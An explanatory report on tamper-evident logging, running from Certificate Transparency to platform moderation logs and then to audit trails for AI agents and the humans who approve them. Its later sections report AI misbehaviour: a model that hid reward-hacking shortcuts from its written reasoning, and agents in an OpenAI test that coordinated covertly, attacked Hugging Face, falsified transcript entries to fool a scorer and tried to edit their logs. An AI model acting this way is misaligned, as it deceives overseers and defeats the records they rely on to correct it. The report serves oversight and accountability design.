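Website owners have the most at stake in monitoring the logs, but many rely on companies to do it for them. Anyone can search the certificates with crt.sh, a free tool that Cloudflare's investigators used. Researchers and browser makers also watch for certificate authorities that break the rules.

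Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) argues that the system offers less protection than its design suggests. Websites want certificates within seconds, so a log's receipt is only a signed promise to add the certificate, within 24 hours under Chrome's rules. Someone who controlled a certificate authority and two logs could issue a certificate with two valid receipts and never publish it. The designers expected browsers to exchange log roots to detect whether a log was showing different versions to different users, but as far as the blog's author knew, no browser had ever done so. Chrome checks a small sample of receipts with Google, but this can reveal a missing certificate only after someone has used it.

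*CTng* (Kong, Damon and colleagues, 2026) still treats split views as an unsolved weakness and proposes a new design. Benjamin and colleagues would have each authority add a certificate to its log and collect witnesses' signatures before issuing the certificate with an inclusion proof. The browser would then receive proof that the certificate has been logged, instead of the current promise that it will be.

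Educated Guesswork still considers the existing system very useful, because most bad certificates come from carelessness, and careless organisations aren't trying to hide their mistakes. Many faults in platforms' records, such as TikTok's impossible dates, also look like carelessness. A public log could expose these even if a determined cheat could sometimes evade it.

### A log for removals and overrides

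A platform could use the same parts to log its moderation. The sketch below keeps everything that identifies people outside the log.

| Information | Where it goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | Log | Entry 48,210,377, 3 March 2026 |
| Action and rule | Log | Removal by software, terrorism rule, version 12 |
| Grounds | Log | Classifier version, score 0.993, threshold 0.99 |
| Approver | Log | None, or a code for the person responsible |
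| Fingerprints of the post and the account | Log | Two hashes |
| The post, the account and the random values | Separate store | The market photograph and its owner |

The platform joins each item, such as an account name, to a long random value before hashing it: fingerprint = H(random value ‖ item). Without the random value, anyone could hash a list of known names and look for a match. To erase the data, the platform deletes the item and the random value. The fingerprint stays in the log, so all the proofs still work, but nobody can feasibly trace it back to the user by guessing.

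The user receives a receipt with the notice of removal. The receipt contains the log entry, the random values, a root signed by the platform and its witnesses, and the inclusion proof, which is about 1 kilobyte. The user's app can check the receipt automatically, and again a month later. When the reviewer restores the photograph on 9 March, the platform adds a new entry that points to entry number 48,210,377, and both entries stay visible.

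A receipt could also help when a platform sends Appeals Centre Europe no content. The user could submit the photograph and its random value, and the Centre could check them against the fingerprint in the log to confirm that it has the right photograph. This works only if the user has exactly the same file, so the platform would have to hash the original upload rather than its compressed copy.

Overrides are harder to cover because nobody receives a removal notice when, for example, a standing exception keeps a politician's post up. The platform should log the exception when somebody approves it, with an end date and a code for the approver, and add an entry each time the exception blocks a removal. People who reported the post could receive a receipt for the outcome. But if only the software flagged the post, nobody outside the company would know to ask about it.

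An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing totals. Every flag should lead to a removal, a human review or a blocked action. Suppose the classifier's own records show 1,000,000 flags, and the log has 900,000 removals, 99,000 reviews and 900 blocked actions. The log is then missing the outcomes of 100 flags. The check is much stronger if different teams control the two sets of records.

The biggest difference from Certificate Transparency is enforcement. A browser can reject an unlogged certificate, but a removal takes effect whether or not it is logged. The platform could imitate browsers by making its deletion software act only after receiving a receipt from the log. Engineers could still bypass that software, so auditors would have to test for other ways to remove content. A platform that doesn't want to be checked would probably do none of this unless a regulator required it.

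### What the log would catch

The design deals unevenly with the six ways in which a record can fail:

| Failure | What the log shows by itself | What else an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | That something changed after witnesses signed the root | A copy, to see the original entry |
| Deleted | That the platform can't prove the entry is still there | A mirror or a user's copy, to recover it |
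| Never written | Nothing, unless the removal already had a number | A receipt, a notice or another system's count |
| False when written | Nothing | The post, the user's account of events or a new test of the model |
| Written late | That the entry came after a particular root | The date of the removal, from the user's notice |
| Lost or withheld | That the platform once committed to data it won't produce | A copy held by somebody else |

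Hashes are best at revealing alteration and deletion, but late entries also become obvious. If the log had 48.3 million entries when witnesses signed it at midnight on 3 March, entry 51,000,000 can't date from that day, whatever is in its date field.

Sequence numbers can reveal omissions, but only if the deletion software assigns each number when it removes something. If 416 and 418 then appear in the log without 417, the platform needs to explain the gap. If the log instead assigns numbers as it stores entries, a removal that never reaches the log leaves no gap.

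An auditor can check for removals that also bypassed the numbering by comparing the log with notices collected from users. If the platform fails to log a share *f* of its removals, the chance that a random sample of *n* notices includes at least one unlogged removal is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one. The users have to supply the sample, because a platform that chose the notices could leave out those for unlogged removals.

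False entries are the hardest problem. X marked almost all its decisions as manual, and a Merkle tree would have preserved that label unchanged. A receipt helps a little, since the user can dispute the stated ground while the evidence is fresh, and the platform can't quietly replace that ground with a better one. But users don't know what score a classifier gave their post, so someone with access to the model would have to run it again to check the score.

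To catch edits like Steve Huffman's on Reddit, the platform would also need to log a fingerprint of every post when the user publishes it.

### Cost, keys and privacy

A tamper-evident log needs only modest computing power. The Transparency Database's 3.7 billion statements in 180 days come to about 239 a second. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, and 10,500 when other hardware produced the signatures. Even the 100 million enforcement attempts a day that Meta reported in 2022 come to fewer than 1,200 a second. Storing a hash of every post would take more space, but 300 billion hashes would fit in about 10 terabytes.

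Running the log without mistakes is harder, because even a small change to the tree breaks its proofs. Educated Guesswork reports that in 2023 DigiCert had to retire a certificate log after a single bit flipped in one entry, and that an outage at Cloudflare made its log miss the deadline for thousands of certificates. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* describes constant trouble with databases and storage, and notes that five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates. Educated Guesswork suggests that, since browsers don't check the proofs, Certificate Transparency could drop its trees and have logs simply sign and publish each certificate.

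That argument is weaker for removals. A certificate log has to answer within seconds, so it issues promises, but a user can wait an hour for proof that a removal is in the log. The platform could add entries in batches and would have time to recover from a fault. If it lost part of the tree, it could close the damaged log and open another, as Benjamin and colleagues propose for certificates. Witnesses would need to treat each new log as an incident and limit how many the platform can open. Otherwise, the platform could hide entries in a log that nobody was watching.

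The log's security also depends on keeping signing keys secret. Someone who steals the platform's key can sign false roots in its name but can't change the roots that witnesses already hold. Stealing the keys of most witnesses would defeat the system. Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes some apps that rely on frozen lists of trusted logs, which include two stand-in logs whose keys are freely available. In those apps, any certificate can pass the check without being in a real log.

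Hash functions can also become unsafe over time. SHA-1, which the Commission still uses for its daily files, was once considered safe. Bayer and colleagues showed how to renew old evidence by using a stronger method to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together, before anyone can break the old method. Haber and Stornetta's original paper suggested renewing the certificate alone, which fails because a forger who can break the old hash could attach the certificate to a different document. A researcher who has saved the Commission's files could apply Bayer and colleagues' method today by using SHA-256 to hash each file together with its checksum and depositing the result with a library.

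Privacy is the most serious objection to a public log. Certificate logs already reveal the names of websites that their owners have not announced. A public list of removals could reveal much more, especially on a small platform, where one entry on a quiet day might identify one person. The platform could therefore publish only the roots, let auditors and approved researchers read the entries, and let users see their own. Publishing a root every hour would also hide the exact times of automated actions, which the Amsterdam appeal court let X withhold.

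Certificate Transparency also raises a privacy problem, because a browser that asks a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. This problem doesn't arise when a user asks a platform for proof about their own removed post, because the platform learns nothing new from the request.

The platform would eventually want to delete old entries too. Benjamin and colleagues allow logs to drop certificates some time after they expire, and Crosby and Wallach describe how an operator can delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. Data protection authorities might also decide that a fingerprint counts as personal data as long as anyone holds the random value behind it. For the market photograph, the platform could erase its copy of that value while the user kept the one in the receipt. This would remove the false link to terrorism from the platform's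 files, and the user could still prove the removal had happened.

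## What should be recorded about an AI agent, and who should write it?

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it matters what goes into the log and who or what writes it. For a removal, one entry can hold most of what an investigator needs, such as the post's fingerprint, the score, the threshold and the rule. An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a single task, and most of them mean little alone, so its record has to show how they connect. For example, reading a settings file, finding a password in it and connecting to another server can each be routine, but together they may amount to a break-in.

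An agent's permissions and instructions can also change while it works. It may start with permission to read files, gain permission to change them an hour later, and then pass part of the work to a second agent with instructions that no person wrote or read.

Investigators who have a removed post and the version of the classifier that scored it can run the classifier again and expect the same score. Rerunning an agent, however, usually produces a different series of actions, because language models generate text partly at random and the files and websites the agent used may have changed. The record therefore needs to include what the agent received at each step and which model it used.

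An agent that can run commands may be working on the machine that stores its log, or may come across a password for it, whereas a classifier that scores photographs has no way to open the platform's log.

### One task in ten entries

Suppose the platform from the earlier examples discovers that its software removed a post with a score of 0.981, although the threshold is 0.99. An engineer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent consists of a language model and a runner, the software that passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results.

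| Time | Event | Contents of the entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Instruction | Engineer 17: "Find out why we removed a post that scored 0.981, and fix it" | Runner |
| 09:00:05 | Start | Model and version, standing instructions, available tools | Runner |
| 09:00:05 | Permission | May read settings and change a test copy, but not the live system | Permission system |
| 09:02:17 | Tool call | Search all servers' settings for the removal threshold | Runner |
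| 09:02:18 | Result | One server has 0.98 instead of 0.99 | Settings store |
| 09:06:40 | Tool call and result | Correct the test copy and run 400 tests, all of which pass | Test system |
| 09:07:02 | Request | Apply change 4f2a to the live system; blocked until a person approves | Permission system |
| 09:31:50 | Human approval | Engineer 22 opened change 4f2a at 09:29:12 and approved it, for ten minutes only | Approval system |
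| 09:32:03 | Tool call | Apply change 4f2a to the live system | Runner |
| 09:32:04 | Result | All servers now have 0.99 | Settings store |

The code 4f2a is a shortened hash of the exact change. If the agent obtained approval for 4f2a and then applied 9c11, the mismatch would show that the engineer had approved a different change. An entry that recorded only "approved" would not reveal the mismatch. The entry also shows that the engineer had the change open for more than two and a half minutes, which rules out an instant click but doesn't prove careful reading.

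A record of an AI agent's decision, like a record of a removal, has to preserve the rules in force at the time. *Poster: Towards ProofWeave* (2026) describes a system that links each decision to a snapshot of the policy at that moment. Its test case is RepoAudit, an AI tool that looks for faults in code. Before a run starts, ProofWeave also records the exact version of the code, the scope of the check, the model and the template for its instructions.

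Some relevant decisions come long before the task, such as the decision to let a version of the model work on the company's systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives events a common format with identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment. An auditor can use the identifiers to list every approval for one live system, or everything that happened to one model between two dates.

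The log should record refusals too. If Engineer 22 had rejected the change, the entry should show what the agent had proposed, who stopped it and why. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an optional field for this, containing the operator's role or pseudonym, a reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

If the agent had asked a second agent to run the tests, an investigator would have to follow the work into another record. Sharif's format links each entry to the one before it in the same session. Its entry for delegated work names the agent that receives the task but has no field for that agent's session. If the second agent were running a hundred sessions at once, the investigator might have trouble finding the right one. A shared task identifier, assigned by the runner and passed along with the work, would solve this.

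The results that agents receive can contain personal data or trade secrets. Sharif therefore requires only a hash of the details that the agent sends to a tool. As with removed posts, the company must keep the originals separately. Otherwise, someone reading the log could confirm that the agent did something at 09:32:03 but couldn't tell what it did.

### Three possible authors

The last column of the example names several systems, because no single one sees everything. They fall into three groups:

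| Author | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its stated plans and reasons | It can omit things, get them wrong or make them up |
| The runner | Text going into and out of the model, requested actions and results | A bug can leave out actions, and an agent that gains control of the runner can falsify them |
| A separate system the agent can't write to | Effects, such as changed settings, delivered emails and approvals | It covers only what passes through it and rarely shows reasons |

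At the end of the task, the agent might report that it found a wrong threshold and corrected it after approval. If it had in fact corrected the live system at 09:10 and asked for approval afterwards, its report could leave that out. The runner's log would show the true order. So would the settings store, even if somebody had altered the runner's log.

The separate system needs information from the agent's side, but the agent shouldn't be able to choose what to send, or to change or delete an entry afterwards. In ProofWeave, for instance, the component that sends records is separate from the ledger that stores them.

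### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A finding that Google published in October 2026 shows how misleading this text can become, even though it seems to explain every action in plain language and can look like the most revealing part of the record.

Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of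 shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. The use of hacking-related terms fell much more, perhaps because the model also wrote about its shortcuts more briefly or in milder words. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

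Google got these numbers from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts. A comparison run suggests that the penalty caused the change. In that run, the reasoning was hidden from the training process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. But even at the start, the model left out about one shortcut in nine, so an account that mentioned no shortcuts never proved that the model had taken none.

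Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to audit trails, because a company that trains its agents to avoid suspicious entries in their own reasoning may get fewer of them without getting better behaviour. It is safer to penalise the bad action, as shown by the runner or a separate system, and not the reasoning.

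The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, since it may be the only evidence of why the agent did something. An admission of wrongdoing in it is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

Software outside the model can produce an incomplete record even when no person or agent is trying to hide anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files to answer employees' questions, and the company's audit log is meant to show which files it opened. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio disclosed that Copilot sometimes gave employees information from files that the log did not show it had opened.

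Korman found the security flaw by accident. While generating log entries to test a feature that Pistachio was developing, he noticed that some of them never appeared. A dishonest employee could cause such a gap on purpose, but it could also happen by chance, so he warned that any company using Copilot probably had an incorrect log. He later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

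Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August and rated it "important", according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Korman said the company had decided not to tell its customers. If so, customers who checked the log for earlier months would have had no warning that a file could have been opened without being logged.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes no specific harm. That is only weakly reassuring, because people would have needed the missing log entries to discover any harm.

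A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log certain changes that administrators made to agents. These changes concerned who could use an agent, how users signed in, whether the agent was published and what it logged. Somebody could therefore have changed an agent's logging without leaving a record.

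Microsoft had fixed its logging of all four kinds of event by 5 October, but by March 2026 it was again logging two of them inconsistently. In the threshold example, a gap like this could hide a change that gave the agent live access before the task began, and every later entry would look authorised.

Checking the hashes in a log would not have revealed either gap, because the entries never existed. A company can find such gaps by having the agent perform known actions, such as opening particular test files, and then looking for the entries, which is what Korman did by accident. If the software fails to log 5% of file openings at random, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. If the fault occurs only in certain circumstances, the tests have to include those circumstances, so variety may matter more than number. Datadog's second finding is a good reason to repeat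 the tests after every update.

### What investigators had after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of the independent evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research reconstructed events from OpenAI's records.

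They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

This is far more evidence than outsiders usually get about a content removal, but it still had gaps:

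| What was missing | Why | What the investigators did |
|---|---|---|
| The time of each action | The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times | Estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones |
| Small parts of most transcripts | Resets of the agents' working environments erased some activity, and some transcripts ended early | Estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
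| Messages from before 6 July | OpenAI replaced the server that held them | Read one transcript from June, which showed that agents were already exchanging messages |
| Messages sent by other routes | Agents used several channels | Searched the transcripts, which suggested that these were a small minority |
| Some true commands and results | Agents had falsified them | Looked for subtler cases and found none |

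To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This check works because the board and the transcripts come from different systems, as do a removal log and users' notices. It would miss an agent that took part in the attack without using the board.

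The falsified entries are the clearest warning about relying on the runner. About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contained tool calls whose record did not match what had happened. For example, a transcript might show one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small, fairly obvious tests. It found no sign of large-scale falsification but could not rule it out, because more skilful tampering would be harder to see.

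At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR examined, their reasoning showed that they wanted to mislead an automated scorer, not human investigators. They expected the scorer to read the transcripts and fail them for getting the right answer by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the false entries still ended up in the investigators' evidence.

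Hash-chaining the transcripts would not have helped with these entries, because they were false from the start. But the steps agents took to prepare the falsification remained visible. Investigators should therefore try to find the earliest point when an agent could have interfered with its runner, and look for independent confirmation of everything after that point.

Some agents also realised that they could edit or delete the log files in their own working environments, and some tried. METR thinks those files would not have been the official record, and it found no case of an agent successfully changing the main transcripts afterwards. Keeping the main copy somewhere else probably protected it.

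The message board record is less certain to be intact, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran the board. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, partly because they had little reason to. The investigators could have checked this if an independent witness had been keeping hourly fingerprints of the board.

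The reasoning that the agents wrote themselves was the most candid part of the record. They discussed falsifying their actions at length but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though somebody with the full transcript could read both. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. That fits Google's finding, although nobody tested the explanation here. Without the reasoning, the investigators would have found it much harder to learn why so many agents joined in.

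The agents also chose their own names on the board and gave one another assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An audit trail that held only OpenAI's original instructions would not have shown any of this. Each message between agents needs an entry with an identifier that the runner assigns, so that an investigator does not have to work out which agent called itself "PHASEONE10841".

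There was so much material that the investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read most of it. These agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for some time before anybody noticed. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the reading agents' analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them.

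Better records would have made some of this work unnecessary. Exact timestamps and links between messages and actions are easy to store when they are created, but OpenAI told METR that recovering the timestamps afterwards was not feasible with the time and computing power available. OpenAI had also deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not query it or reproduce its behaviour.

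### AuditWeave and its 2,000 tests

Chaining an agent's entries adds little technical burden. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a free software library that records the steps behind an AI-assisted conclusion. The library logs six kinds of event: a source document, the retrieval of material from it, a transformation of data, a model's output, a decision, and a person's sign-off.

Each event in AuditWeave links to the ones it depends on. A reviewer can trace a statement such as "third-quarter revenue was $4.2 million" back through the calculation to the original file. These links suit agents better than a plain list, because an action may depend on several earlier ones and not on the entry just before it. In the threshold example, the last tool call would link to both the approval and the tests.

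Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to a simple list with no protection. That is 93 times as long, but recording 5,000 events in a task would still take only about 0.11 seconds, which is usually less than a single call to a language model. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani then used test software to tamper with the log 2,000 times, with 500 trials each of editing an event, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a false one. AuditWeave detected every change. This is a useful check for programming errors, but more trials would add almost nothing because, as Nakrani points out, the result follows from how a hash chain works.

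AuditWeave can't on its own detect tampering by someone who controls the file and recomputes every later hash, and the trials did not cover this case. Nakrani defers storing hashes with an outside party to future work. The design also assumes that the software records events accurately. If the falsified tool calls from the Hugging Face case had been recorded in AuditWeave, they would have passed every test.

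Harder tests would be more informative. To test the arrangements around the log, a tester could take full control of the machine that stores it, rewrite an entry and all the hashes after it, and see whether anybody outside notices. A tester could also check whether the log is complete by running an agent through a hundred known actions and counting the entries.

### Two proposals for a common format

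Every supplier of agents can currently choose its own log format, which makes it hard to follow a task across several companies' systems. Two people have sent proposals for a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anybody can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed either proposal or adopted it as a standard.

Sharif's draft, from March 2026, was due to expire on 29 September unless he renewed it. It has 11 compulsory fields and seven types of action, including tool calls, delegation to another agent and escalation to a person. The agent's software version is compulsory but the language model's name is optional, so a log could have every compulsory field filled in and still not show which model made the decisions.

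The draft also defines the agent as the model together with the software around it, and this agent produces the records. The software makes any digital signature on a record with the agent's own key. If the model can access that key, it can put a valid signature on a false entry. The format would be much stronger if a separate system held the key and signed the records.

*NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026), a draft published in August and valid until February 2027, separates the agent further from its record. It has software capture the reasoning as it arrives from the model's supplier, and each action at the point where a system carries it out, so that investigators can rely on the record without trusting the agent. The draft also requires operators to treat any failure to record as a security event. Under that rule, they would have had to treat the gap in Copilot's log as a security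 event as soon as somebody noticed it.

An operator who uses Ruvalcaba's format can keep the reasoning in full, keep only its hash, or keep neither, but must always record its length. An auditor could then confirm, without reading the reasoning, that the expected model produced a normal amount of it before an action. That protects confidential information, but the length doesn't show what the reasoning contained, so an auditor who suspects something will need the text. In Google's training run, for example, the model could have written just as much while mentioning fewer of its shortcuts.

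Neither approach settles what an agent should do when its log stops working. A company could make the runner wait for confirmation from the log before every action, but then even a short outage would stop all work. A more practical rule would require confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse or need a person's approval. In the threshold example, the agent could keep reading settings during an outage but could not change the live system.

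### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. An agent's class depends mainly on what it is used for, not on how independently it acts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that repairs a platform's settings probably would not.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

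Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, to keep the automatic logs that are under their control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

Sharif's draft wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards or common specifications. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained that requirement, but the final article does not. None of the three articles explicitly requires the log to be tamper-evident or to be written by a separate system, so a provider could try to comply with a log that its own agent can edit. A regulator might still object under the Act's general rules on accuracy and cybersecurity.

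The draft's starting date of 2 August 2026 is also outdated. The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply then, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

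Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because some faults take longer to become known. Bargury disclosed the gap in Copilot's log about a year before Microsoft fixed it. A customer who kept logs for only six months would have deleted half of that year's entries before learning that some were missing.

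## Who checks the people who approve, override and inspect AI agents?

In the threshold example, the log shows that Engineer 22 opened the agent's change before approving it, but not whether the engineer would have approved anything the agent proposed. People can also stop an agent, widen its permissions, switch off its monitoring, or limit what outsiders can read about it. Any of these powers can cause or hide a failure, so the audit trail has to cover the people who hold them.

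### Five powers and the traces they should leave

| Power | What the log entry needs | Where an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The exact action, the approver, what they saw, and when they opened it and decided | The affected system's own record of changes |
| Stopping the agent | Who gave the order, when, and when each process ended | The last commands that other systems received |
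| Widening its permissions | The old and new permissions, who granted them, why, and until when | The permission system's settings |
| Switching off monitoring | Who did it, which part, and for how long | A gap in regular signals to an outside witness |
| Editing or redacting a report | The place and length of each cut, the ground, and who decided | A hash of the original, deposited before the company reviewed it |

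A decision not to stop an agent leaves no trace unless the log also records warnings. If a warning reached Engineer 22 at 09:10 and the agent kept running until 09:40, an investigator would need to know that the warning arrived and whether anyone opened it.

Monitoring has a similar problem, because software can't report that somebody has switched it off. The monitor could send a short "still recording" signal to a witness every minute, so that a missing signal would be evidence that recording had stopped. The company would still have to explain whether a person or a fault caused the gap.

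Users can easily give an agent broader permissions than they intend. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write standing rules that approve certain commands in advance. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent do almost anything, because it can write and run its own Python programs. The log might then contain thousands of actions that no person considered, all approved by one line in a settings file. An investigator therefore needs the history of the rule itself, as with the standing exceptions in Meta's cross-check system.

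### Two-person approval and emergency access

Under two-person approval, whoever proposes an action can't also approve it. Software teams commonly require a colleague to review an engineer's code before it goes live. Agents create a loophole, because an engineer who asks an agent to write a change can then approve it as if a colleague had written it. When GitHub, a platform for sharing code, launched a coding agent in 2025, it barred the developer who assigned a task from giving the required approval for the result.

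In the threshold example, Engineer 17 gave the instruction and Engineer 22 approved the change. If Engineer 17 had done both, the log would still have named an agent and an engineer, but only one person would have been involved. An auditor can find such cases by tracing each approved action back to the person who started the task.

Sometimes nobody is available to give a second approval. Many hospitals handle this with an arrangement called "break the glass". A doctor treating an unconscious patient can open a restricted medical record without the usual permission, and the system logs the access so that somebody can review it later.

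A company could do the same for its agents. An engineer handling an outage at 3 a.m. could give an agent live access without a second person's approval, but the system would write the log entry first, so that a dishonest engineer couldn't leave it out. It would also alert a colleague and withdraw the access after an hour. Stopping an agent should never need a second person's approval, since a delay will usually do more damage than an unnecessary stop.

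Emergency access stops working as a safeguard when people use it every day, because nobody can review that many exceptions one by one. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission requests, and the setting for it originally had "dangerously" in its name. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

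### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless. Anthropic thinks many users click by reflex, and notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That difference gives some support to Anthropic's view, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

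A better test uses requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

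| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a weaker backup than the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

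Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring two people to approve each command is good protection against one dishonest engineer, but it does little when both approvers are tired. If two people with the testers' habits worked independently, at least one of them would refuse a dangerous command 1 − 0.864² = 25% of the time at the average refusal rate of 13.6%. After 50 requests, this would fall to about 10%.

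The testers were not risking their own projects, so the study may understate how careful people are at work. Anthropic also ran the study while making the case for its own product. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may do riskier work in one mode than the other, and a model graded the harm.

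An early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. An auditor could make the same mistake if a log recorded an approval but not the exact action.

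Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Human approvers often see those explanations and may be influenced by them, so a log should preserve them.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By default, it blocks agents from disabling logging or changing their own permissions, and it returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert. A log could help by recording how many requests the approver had already handled that day.

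### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
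- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Under Article 14, if a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the organisation also may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Article 12's logging rules cover these checks, but for other high-risk systems neither article explicitly requires a record of each approval, refusal or stop.

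A company could provide training, a clear screen and a stop button, and still have overseers who refuse only one dangerous request in 20. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, and could gather the evidence it would need by planting dangerous requests among real ones, as in Anthropic's study. For most high-risk systems, the regulator will have to wait until December 2027, when Article 14 starts to apply to them.

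### Who inspects the companies?

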